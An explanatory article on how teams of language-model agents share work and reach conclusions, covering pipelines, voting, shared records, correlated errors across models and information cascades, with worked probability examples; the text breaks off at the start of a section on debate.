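# How teams of AI agents reach joint conclusions: sequential pipelines, parallel agents with shared results, and the spread of errors

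## How a team of language-model agents divides work and shares results

A language-model agent is a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop with instructions, a memory and usually some tools. A basic chatbot answers a prompt and stops, while an agent receives a goal as text, writes a plan, acts on it through a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer), reads the result, and repeats the cycle until it has finished. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in similar terms. It also lists a limit that explains much of why teams exist. The model can take in only a certain amount of text at a time, called its context window, and the agent's instructions, past steps and tool output must all share that space.

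Developers often assign several agents to one task. In some teams, each agent passes its work to the next, while in others the agents investigate in parallel and read each other's results. The arrangement affects how the team reaches a joint conclusion and what happens when one agent makes a mistake.

Agents in a team are separate because each has its own context, and they can all run on the same model. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines a team as multiple instances of a language model with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. Four agents may therefore be one model running four times with four sets of instructions. Conversely, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a model that rereads and corrects its own draft as a single agent, because all the reasoning still happens in one loop.

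The usual reasons for using a team are to divide labour, work around limited context, save time and check work. An agent with forty tools for three business systems tends to confuse similar operations, and three agents with a dozen tools each have less to confuse. In an example from Anthropic, a support agent diagnosing a technical fault also looks up the customer's order, which adds two thousand or more tokens (words or pieces of words) of purchase and shipping details to its context. A separate lookup agent can read those details and send back only fifty to a hundred tokens.

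Roitman (2026) says in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that agents can work on independent parts of a task at once and so finish in much less time. Anthropic agrees but notes that a team does far more computation in total, because every agent needs its own context and the results must be summarised. It sees thoroughness as the main benefit. Roitman adds that a lone agent's subtly wrong answer goes unchallenged, whereas a second agent can criticise the answer or derive it again from scratch.

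All these gains depend on hand-offs, the text or files that one agent passes to the next, and a hand-off leaves out some of the information its author had. Anthropic compares a chain of hand-offs to the "telephone game", in which a message degrades with each retelling. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program does not have the programming agent's reasons for choosing one design over another.

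### Five arrangements

In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order. Each agent builds on the output of the one before it, and the last agent's output is the team's conclusion. In Roitman's example, the steps are research, outline, draft, edit and format. The agents don't vote, and they don't compare answers unless the designer adds a check.

Independent parallel agents work at the same time without seeing each other's work, and each sends its output to an aggregator. If all the agents have answered the same question, the aggregator can take a vote. In the general form Roitman gives, the aggregator adds up the weights of the agents behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. An agent with weight 3 outvotes two agents with weight 1 each, and with equal weights the most common answer wins. If the agents have worked on different parts of the question, the aggregator has to write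 a synthesis instead of taking a vote. The synthesis can be simple. Kim and colleagues chose an aggregator that joins the outputs together without comparing them, so two contradictory findings would both appear in the final output.

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to the other agents and combines their results. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) illustrates this with a code review, in which separate workers examine security, test coverage, style and architecture. If the security worker finds a flaw in the login system that affects the architecture worker's analysis, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, or the architecture worker will not learn of it.

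In a debate, each agent answers, then reads all the other agents' answers and revises its own over several rounds, until the agents agree, the rounds run out or a judge picks a position. Because every pair of agents is connected, four agents need six connections and ten need forty-five, whereas an orchestrator would need only one per worker.

The remaining arrangement replaces messages with a shared record (a forum, file store, blackboard or repository) that all agents can read and write. The blackboard comes from speech-recognition systems of the 1970s, above all Hearsay-II, in which separate modules for sounds, words and grammar posted their guesses to a shared data structure. *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on program-writing agents, distinguishes a blackboard from simple shared memory because hypotheses, constraints and partial results accumulate on the blackboard, and every agent can reason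 from them before any agent has finished.

Anthropic describes a research team whose agents share results as they work, with one agent each on academic literature, industry reports, patents and news. When the literature agent records an important researcher, the industry agent can read the entry at once and look into that researcher's company. Working versions of such teams have been built for software. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents working on one codebase. In a test with larger software projects, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository.

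A team may also have agents whose only job is to maintain the shared record. The system in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) has a critic, which points out errors in the record and prompts the agents responsible for them to reconsider, and a conflict-resolver, which looks for entries that contradict each other.

Real systems mix these forms. According to Anthropic, a common hybrid uses an orchestrator for the overall job and a shared store for the part where the agents need each other's findings.

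### The order of work and what each agent can see

Visibility here means how much an agent can see of the other agents' work, which is separate from when the agent works. In order of increasing visibility, an agent may see nothing, the last hand-off, all completed outputs, or work in progress.

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agent teams, developers can change what each agent in a sequence sees without changing the agents or their order. By default, each agent receives the previous agent's full conversation, both input and response, so the text accumulates down the line. If the developer changes one setting, each agent receives only the previous agent's response. In its documentation, Microsoft suggests this narrower setting for translation chains and gradual refinement, where an agent should transform the text in front of it and earlier turns might influence it.

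| Order of work | What each agent sees of the others' work | Where this occurs |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | Nothing | Workers that an orchestrator calls in turn |
| One after another | The last hand-off only | Pipeline that passes on responses alone |
| One after another | Every earlier output | Pipeline that passes on the whole conversation |
| At the same time | Nothing | Independent parallel agents with an aggregator |
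| At the same time, in rounds | All answers from the previous round | Debate |
| At the same time | Work in progress | Parallel agents with a shared record |

The table leaves out some possibilities. Roitman describes two compromises between passing on everything and passing on very little: a summary, which is short but may omit the detail that mattered, and a search that retrieves only the relevant excerpts. Agents that share a record also don't have to work simultaneously. In the blackboard system with the critic, a control unit repeatedly selects which agents act, based on the board's current contents.

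The field's inconsistent use of "sequential" and "shared" blurs the distinction. Microsoft's documentation uses "sequential" for a pipeline, Anthropic uses it for workers that run one after another under an orchestrator, and Kim and colleagues use it for rounds of debate in which every agent reads what all the others wrote. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication in agent teams, classifies MetaGPT, a team of software-writing agents, as a blackboard system because its agents post to a common repository. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* distinguishes MetaGPT, whose common memory only helps to store knowledge, from its own design, in which agents communicate only through the board. Readers therefore need to know which agents could read what, and when, to interpret a claim about "sequential" or "shared" teams.

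An agent may see everything the other agents have written and still lack access to the evidence, because it has no way to open the document they were writing about.

### Consensus, propagation and single points of failure

Agents reach consensus when enough of them give the same answer to satisfy a stated rule, such as unanimity or a two-thirds majority, whether or not the answer is right. False consensus is stable agreement on a wrong answer. A team can also reach a conclusion without consensus. A pipeline has no step that checks whether its agents agree. Sander and colleagues list majority voting, consensus-seeking and a judge agent as the typical ways to settle on one solution, and a judge can rule while the other agents still disagree.

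Error propagation is the spread of one agent's mistake into the work of others. The standard defence in a pipeline is a gate, a check that work must pass before the next agent receives it. Microsoft advises against using a sequence where early stages may produce poor output and there is no reasonable way to stop later stages from building on it. How well a gate works depends on its criteria. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

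A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. In a pipeline without gates, every stage is a single point of failure. With independent parallel agents, it is the aggregator, which can misreport the agents' answers even when they are all sound. In a system run by an orchestrator, Roitman observes that the entire system fails if the orchestrator hallucinates (produces a confident falsehood) or gets confused. In a debate that ends with a judge, the judge is a single point of failure.

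Anthropic recommends shared state, a record that all the agents can read and write, to designers who want no single point of failure. If one agent stops, the others can continue, whereas losing a coordinator halts everything. This works for stopped agents, at least while the store itself stays up, but a false entry can still spread errors because every agent may read it and build on it. *Beyond Self-Talk* calls for protecting the central store against misinformation and malicious input as well as bottlenecks.

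All five arrangements rely on a base model. If every agent runs on the same one, and that model tends to misread a certain kind of table, then four agents may misread the table in the same way, and a vote or debate among them may not reveal the mistake. Mistakes that agents tend to make together are called correlated errors.

### One misread figure in two teams

Suppose a company's annual costs rose from $40 million to $46 million, and its managers ask four agents to find out why. Most of the increase came from wages, which rose by $4.2 million. Energy costs rose by $1.2 million, and freight costs by $0.6 million, from $2.1 million to $2.7 million. One agent misreads the accounts and puts this year's freight bill at $7.2 million.

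In the pipeline, that agent comes first and has to find the item that rose most. It subtracts correctly from the wrong figure and writes that freight went up by $5.1 million out of a total of $6 million. The second agent has to explain the rise in freight. It searches the supplier contracts and finds a fuel surcharge that a carrier introduced in March. The surcharge is real but accounts for only part of the true $0.6 million rise. The third agent works out remedies and proposes a change of carrier, and the fourth writes the report. None of the last three made a mistake in its own task, yet the report doesn't mention wages. The error is also more persuasive than when the first agent made it, because it now has a cause, a date and a contract to support it.

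Letting the fourth agent read all three earlier outputs would not help much by itself. It would find the same $5.1 million in each, because only the first agent opened the accounts. The increases in the first agent's full table add up to $10.5 million, but the total rise is $6 million. If the first agent handed on that table, a gate with a few lines of code to compare the two sums would stop the hand-off.

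Suppose the four agents instead work in parallel and post their findings to a shared file. One reads the accounts, one the payroll, one the suppliers' invoices and one the energy bills. The accounts agent posts the same wrong freight figure. If the invoice agent has already added up the carriers' invoices and found a total of $2.7 million, it posts the contradiction. The accounts agent rereads the page and corrects its entry, the payroll agent reports $4.2 million, and the team concludes that wages drove the increase. The error was caught because two agents had worked out the freight bill from different sources and the shared file let them compare figures before the team reached its conclusion.

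The same team can go wrong if the false entry appears early. The invoice agent reads it, stops adding up invoices and looks for reasons why freight costs rose, which leads it to the March surcharge. The payroll agent switches from wage rates to overtime in the loading bay, and the energy agent looks into diesel prices. The accounts agent reads these entries and treats them as confirmation. The file now holds four consistent accounts of a freight problem, and an agent writing the conclusion would count four sources where there is only one. This false consensus would not be visible in the final text. To discover that three of the entries stemmed from the fourth, someone would have to read the trace, the full log of what the agents wrote, read and did.

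Without the record, the accounts agent's post could not have diverted the other three agents, but no agent could have corrected it either. Both freight figures would have gone to the aggregator, which might not have compared them.

How the record handles disagreement also matters a great deal. In Roitman's sample code for a blackboard, each entry has a confidence score, and a new entry cannot replace one with a higher score. If the accounts agent posts $7.2 million with a confidence of 0.95 and the invoice agent then posts $2.7 million, the correct figure, under the same heading at 0.9, the code rejects the invoice agent's entry. A conflict-resolver like the one in the 2025 blackboard system could instead flag the contradiction and name the agents involved, if both figures had reached the board.

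## What probability theory predicts for chains and for votes

The freight pipeline failed because its first agent misread one number. Probability theory can estimate how likely such a failure is in a chain of agents, and how much a vote among parallel agents protects against it. These estimates rest on assumptions that often fail when agents run on similar models.

### A chain without checks

Suppose each agent in a pipeline independently does its step correctly with probability p, and the conclusion is right only if every step is. A pipeline of n agents then reaches a correct conclusion with probability pⁿ. If each agent is right 95% of the time, that probability is about 0.60 for ten agents, 0.36 for twenty, and 0.006 for a hundred.

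The formula assumes that errors are independent, that no agent corrects them and that every step is necessary. Real pipelines can violate all three assumptions. A step that only formats the report can go wrong without making the conclusion false. Errors may also cluster, because some tasks are hard for every agent in the chain. Clustering helps a chain because it concentrates the errors on fewer tasks. Suppose no agent ever errs on half of the tasks, while on the other half each agent is right 90% of the time. The average is still 95% per step, but ten steps now succeed with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.67.

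Repairing errors changes the result more. If a gate after each step finds and fixes a fraction r of the errors, a step that was correct with probability p before the gate is correct with probability p + (1 − p)r after it. For p = 0.95 and r = 0.5 this is 0.975, and ten steps all succeed with probability 0.78. With r = 0.8 that probability rises to 0.90. But a gate can also spoil correct work. At 95% accuracy, correct steps outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, so a gate that repairs half of the errors does net harm if it spoils more than about 2.6% of the correct steps.

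Even with such gates, success falls towards zero as the chain grows, because any error that slips through stays in the work. The outcome is different if every later agent gets another chance to repair it. Let xₙ be the probability that the work is correct after n steps, and let an agent that receives wrong work put it right with probability r. Then

xₙ₊₁ = p·xₙ + r(1 − xₙ),

and xₙ levels off at r / (1 − p + r). With p = 0.95 and r as low as 0.1, the work is correct with probability 0.73 after ten steps and never falls below 0.67, however long the chain. But r depends on what the later agents can see. In the freight pipeline it was close to zero, because only the first agent had opened the accounts.

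### What a hand-off can carry

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on what those later agents could have done. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that the first agent has, and M the message it writes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because M comes from C alone, the inequality gives

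I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

An agent holding C could write M for itself and then apply whatever rule the receiver uses to get an answer from M. The best possible reader of C therefore errs no more often than the best possible reader of M.

For example, suppose a file identifies which of eight equally likely suppliers raised its prices. That is three bits of information. If one agent tells the next only that the supplier is one of four haulage firms, it passes on one bit, and the next agent can name the right firm at most a quarter of the time, however well it reasons.

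The inequality limits how well the best possible reader can do, and real models fall short of that limit, so a second agent may well reason better from a hand-off than the first did from the source. The second agent can also correct the first agent's mistake if the hand-off contains the evidence against it, as the first agent's full table would have in the freight case.

The argument fails when the later agent can reopen the source, run a new search or test a program, because its information is then no longer limited to M. It also fails when the agent holding C cannot use all of it. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the comparison between one agent and a team: the total amount of reasoning stays fixed, and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. Tran and Kiela themselves assume perfect use of context, and predict that teams become competitive as that assumption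 fails. For example, an agent that reads only ten relevant pages may get more out of them than one that has the same ten among a thousand.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost over a series of hand-offs, using 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. One agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. A chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. When each new agent instead received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss.

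Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record, while the next player still received only 300 characters. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. Most of the damage had come from writing summaries of summaries. If each writer sees only one round and the previous writer's guesses, a rule that takes several rounds to notice never gets into the note. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. This suggests that the agent writing a hand-off in a pipeline should have access to the original material, even if the next agent sees only the hand-off.

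### Votes among independent agents

Parallel agents that answer the same question can protect each other in another way, by voting. The classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Take five agents, each right with probability 0.7, who choose between two answers and err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
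- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. With eleven such agents the figure is 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting on competition mathematics, explains that this result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, requires independent errors and an accuracy above one half. If accuracy is below one half, a majority vote is right less often than a single agent. For example, five agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

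A vote can do better than this when there are more than two possible answers, provided the wrong votes are spread over different answers. For example, two correct agents out of five win if the other three each give a different wrong answer.

Voting helps less when agents share some of their errors. Suppose that half of the time all five agents give one common answer, which is right with probability 0.7, and otherwise they answer independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.84, or about 0.77, so the advantage of voting over a single agent is half what it was. Adding more voters cannot raise the probability above 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

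In this mixture the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together. Statisticians often convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula gives the number of independent agents whose share of correct votes would vary as much as that of n correlated agents. Five agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* calculates that eight attempts with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent attempts, and *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand voters with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to about ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

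*Odds Law* proves that a large group's vote still converges on the truth when its members share an influence, provided that each member remains more likely to be right than wrong whatever that influence happens to be. In that case, correlation between members only slows the convergence. When a shared cause makes members more likely to be wrong than right on some questions, the error rate has a floor that adding members cannot remove.

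This can happen even when the agents have no contact. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which averages to 0.7. If it answers each question five times independently and the majority answer is taken, the vote is right on 99% of the first group and under 1% of the second. Its overall accuracy is about 0.75, instead of the 0.84 in Condorcet's calculation, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.75. Clustered errors, which helped the chain, remove most of the benefit of voting.

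### How often models make the same mistake

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this effect on estimation tasks in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open models for rough estimates of unknown quantities and averaged the answers of teams of agents running on the same model. On a given question, the agents' deviations from their model's usual answer were unrelated, as independence requires. But the usual answer was wrong, often by more than a factor of ten. Averaging the answers of thirty agents therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single agent. If the answers had scattered around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

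Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies. A designer who picks the best available models may therefore get a team that is more likely to agree when wrong.

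Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller open models correlated at only 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5. Independence is valuable among agents of similar quality, but here it did not make up for the smaller judges' much lower accuracy. On the same 400 pairs of responses, a majority of the three stronger judges was right 93% of the time and a majority of the ten weaker ones 60% (with ties counted as wrong).

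Several studies find that a vote among models of unequal accuracy scores lower than the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5% alone. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models and found that their votes averaged ten percentage points below the best member on hard questions. But when Chen matched the members for accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated runs of the best model by about three points.

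Chen also shows why pairwise correlations between models are not enough to determine how often all the models are wrong at once. Suppose that on a fraction π of questions every model is wrong, and that on the rest each errs independently with probability a. The chance that all m models are wrong is then π + (1 − π)aᵐ, which approaches π as m grows. A vote cannot pick an answer that no model gave, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − π. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%.

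The question format also mattered. Chen found that at least one model answered each graduate-level science question correctly when the questions were multiple-choice, perhaps because some model in a large pool will guess correctly. With the options removed, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions. Agents usually write free text, so the multiple-choice result probably understates how often they all fail.

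Decades ago, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using the original specification and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had read.

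Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller benefit. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that expected gain.

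Choosing models from different companies is therefore a reasonable precaution, but their errors may still be correlated. Hossain and colleagues found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide. They measured how much two models' texts had in common by how much space a compression program saved when it stored them together. Pairs with little in common by this measure agreed on wrong answers about half as much as the most similar pairs, after correcting for chance. Differences in the texts' meaning barely predicted this agreement. A designer who has past questions with known answers can count shared errors directly instead of relying on such proxies.

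### Triple redundancy and common causes

Engineers of safety-critical machines use a standard form of voting called triple modular redundancy, in which three units do the same job and a voter passes on the majority's output. The system fails when at least two units fail. If each unit fails independently with probability q, this happens with probability 3q² − 2q³, so a 10% failure rate per unit gives a 2.8% failure rate for the system. Voting offers no protection against a common-cause failure, an event such as a loss of power that defeats all three units at once. If a fifth of each unit's failures have a common cause, the system fails 3.9% of the time, and the common cause accounts for over half of those failures.

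*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied this analysis to a pipeline that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a safety agent reads the images and returns the hazard codes. The researchers replaced the safety agent with three, running on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A voter kept each code that a majority reported.

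Voting among copies of the last agent cannot correct an error that all of them receive from upstream. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong substance, three safety agents can all read it correctly and agree on the wrong codes. Suppose the upstream agents deliver a wrong page 5% of the time and each safety agent misreads 10% of the pages. The pipeline is then right 85.5% of the time with one safety agent and 92.3% with a majority vote of three that err independently. Adding more safety agents cannot raise this above 95%. Tunctürk and colleagues argue this point, but their test could not show it, because all the safety agents read saved copies of the correct pages. Measuring how often later agents pass on an upstream error requires experiments with planted errors.

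The voter's own failures also limit reliability. If the voter fails with probability v, and too many agents fail with probability F, the whole arrangement fails with probability v + (1 − v)F, which is never less than v. The researchers estimate that a voter that failed on 5% of substances would remove most of the trio's advantage over its middle member.

The test covered nine substances, and each model ran ten times on each. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 runs and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70, correcting 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the run where it failed, a server error had removed Gemini's answer, and one of the two remaining agents had omitted a code. The vote therefore protected well against Qwen, the weakest model, but showed no improvement over GPT-5-mini, the best. Nine substances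 are too few to tell whether the vote or GPT-5-mini alone is more reliable, especially as all of Gemini's failures were on a single substance.

### A vote at every step

A team's accuracy depends on where it votes as well as on how many votes it takes. In a chain of 100 steps, each 95% accurate, a single run is right with probability 0.006, so running the whole chain several times and voting on the final answers will almost always fail. Voting at every step lets the team correct an error before the next agent builds on it.

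Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule under which agents keep voting on a step until one answer leads every other by k votes. To see how reliable this is, take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. Any sequence of votes that ends in a correct win contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa, and the result is a sequence that ends in a wrong win. The original is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p / (1 − p))ᵏ. Since this holds for every such pair, the odds of a correct win are (p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and its probability is

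pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.95 and k = 3, the odds that a step succeeds are 19³, or 6,859 to 1. The probability that 100 steps all succeed is (6,859 / 6,860)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.986, compared with 0.006 without voting. Most steps end after three votes, so the extra computation is modest.

| Required lead, k | Average votes per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
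| 1 (no real vote) | 1.0 | 0.006 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.758 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.986 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 5.6 | above 0.999 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 6.7 | above 0.999 | 0.979 |

All figures in the table assume p = 0.95 and independent errors. Each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by 19, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the chain's length.

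Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models from 2025 had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks. The new system gave each move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. The agent received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. With k = 3, the system completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

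The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model had become confused. Short answers were wrong about once in a thousand times, while answers beyond roughly 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Long answers were rare, so discarding them had little effect on the average error rate, but it did more to reduce shared errors. With looser rules, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

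The puzzle suited the method in several ways. The steps were small and similar, and the agents received a ready-made strategy. Each step had one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. The hand-off lost no needed information, because the next agent only had to know the position of the disks, not anything else about earlier steps. The errors were also nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times.

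One step with a high error rate could have made the whole run likely to fail. If the model had been right only 40% of the time on one move, and its errors had all been the same wrong answer, a vote with k = 3 would have chosen correctly with probability 0.23, and the whole run would have had at most that chance of success. One step did need 18 rounds of voting before an answer won. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to reduce such shared errors. They leave open which important problems can be divided into steps this small. For example, explaining why a company's costs rose involves no fixed list of moves, and two correct explanations would rarely match word for word.

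## What theory predicts when agents see each other's answers

A vote is most useful when agents reach their answers separately. In many teams, however, agents read earlier answers before giving their own. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1990s, and philosophers of science have studied a version in which the agents also choose what to investigate. A recent model covers debates among language models.

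### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the information cascade model in 1992. A cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the model using a simple version with two possible answers.

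Suppose a company's costs rose because of either wages or freight, and the two causes are equally likely at the start. Agents post their answers one after another. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the other agents' evidence. An agent can read the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and it flips a coin if the two causes look equally likely.

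The first agent follows its evidence and posts "freight". If the second agent's evidence also points to freight, it posts the same. If its evidence points to wages, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second agent picks one of the two answers at random.

Now suppose both agents have posted "freight", but the third agent's evidence points to wages. The third agent can work out how likely the two posts were under each answer:

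- if freight is the cause: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- if wages are the cause: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

The posts favour freight by about 3.05 to 1. The agent's own evidence favours wages by only 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The combined odds still favour freight by 1.31 to 1, a probability of 57%, so a rational agent posts "freight" against its own evidence.

The third agent would have posted "freight" whatever its evidence was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its post. The fourth agent therefore faces the same odds as the third and makes the same choice, as does every later agent. A hundred matching posts then contain no more evidence than the first two.

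If the first two agents disagree, which happens 21% of the time, their posts cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. Each pair therefore has a 59.5% chance of starting a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of starting a wrong one, and a 21% chance of leaving the question open for the next pair. Of the cascades that start, 0.595 / 0.79, or about 75%, are correct. For evidence that is right with probability p, the general formula is

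P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

About a quarter of cascades therefore end on the wrong answer, however many agents follow.

In Banerjee's version, agents choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which is right, and some agents have no evidence at all. An exact copy of an earlier choice may be right, but a choice that is only close to the right option earns nothing. Agents therefore copy, and the group can again settle on a mistake.

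### Sharing answers and sharing evidence

Eleven agents with the same evidence would do much better if they answered before seeing each other's answers. Their majority would be right 92% of the time, as in Condorcet's calculation. In a cascade, most of the evidence is never reflected in the agents' answers.

Posting the evidence along with the answer also solves the problem. The third agent might still answer "freight", but the fourth could read the evidence for wages and take it into account. The eleventh agent would have eleven pieces of evidence and, by weighing them, would be right 92% of the time.

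Sharing only some of the evidence may not prevent wrong cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a variant in which each agent sees all earlier answers but only its immediate predecessor's evidence. Wrong cascades still form and can last forever. A pipeline has the same weakness if its hand-offs list every earlier answer but give reasons only for the last one.

A slightly better first agent can make the group worse. If its evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second agent should trust the first agent's post over its own contrary evidence. Every later agent then copies the first, so the group is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when all the agents are equally accurate at 70%. A team that lets its strongest model post first risks this loss. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, reduced this kind of influence by having its judges vote from least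 to most senior.

The effect is similar if gathering evidence takes even a little effort. The second agent's evidence could at best produce a tie with the first agent's post, so the second agent has no reason to gather it, and neither does any later agent. In the freight example, the invoice agent similarly stopped adding up invoices when it read the false entry.

| What the eleventh agent can use | Chance that it is right |
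|---|---|
| Its own evidence only | 70% |
| Earlier answers, when evidence has a small cost | 70% |
| Earlier answers, when the first agent is right 71% of the time | 71% |
| Its own evidence and earlier answers given in turn | 75% |
| Its own evidence and ten answers given independently | 92% |
| Its own evidence and all earlier evidence | 92% |

Rational agents know that a cascade rests on little evidence, so a small amount of new public evidence can break it, and a long cascade is no harder to break than a short one. If someone posts another piece of evidence for wages, the odds for freight fall from 3.05 to 1.31, and the next agent whose own evidence points to wages will answer "wages".

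Agents that mistake copied answers for independent ones are much harder to correct. Such an agent would take ten "freight" posts as odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of freight, when the justified odds are about 3 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues review models in which agents who make this mistake become certain of a wrong answer. Language models may not reason like the rational agents in the theory, but Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found herding in all 13 models they tested.

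If agents sometimes receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier posts, the group eventually settles on the truth, although this may take a long time. An agent that can run a decisive test can therefore see earlier answers more safely, and is more useful late in a sequence, than one that can only offer another judgement.

### Debate as a martingale

In a debate, agents first answer independently and then discuss their answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked whether the discussion adds anything to a vote on the first answers.

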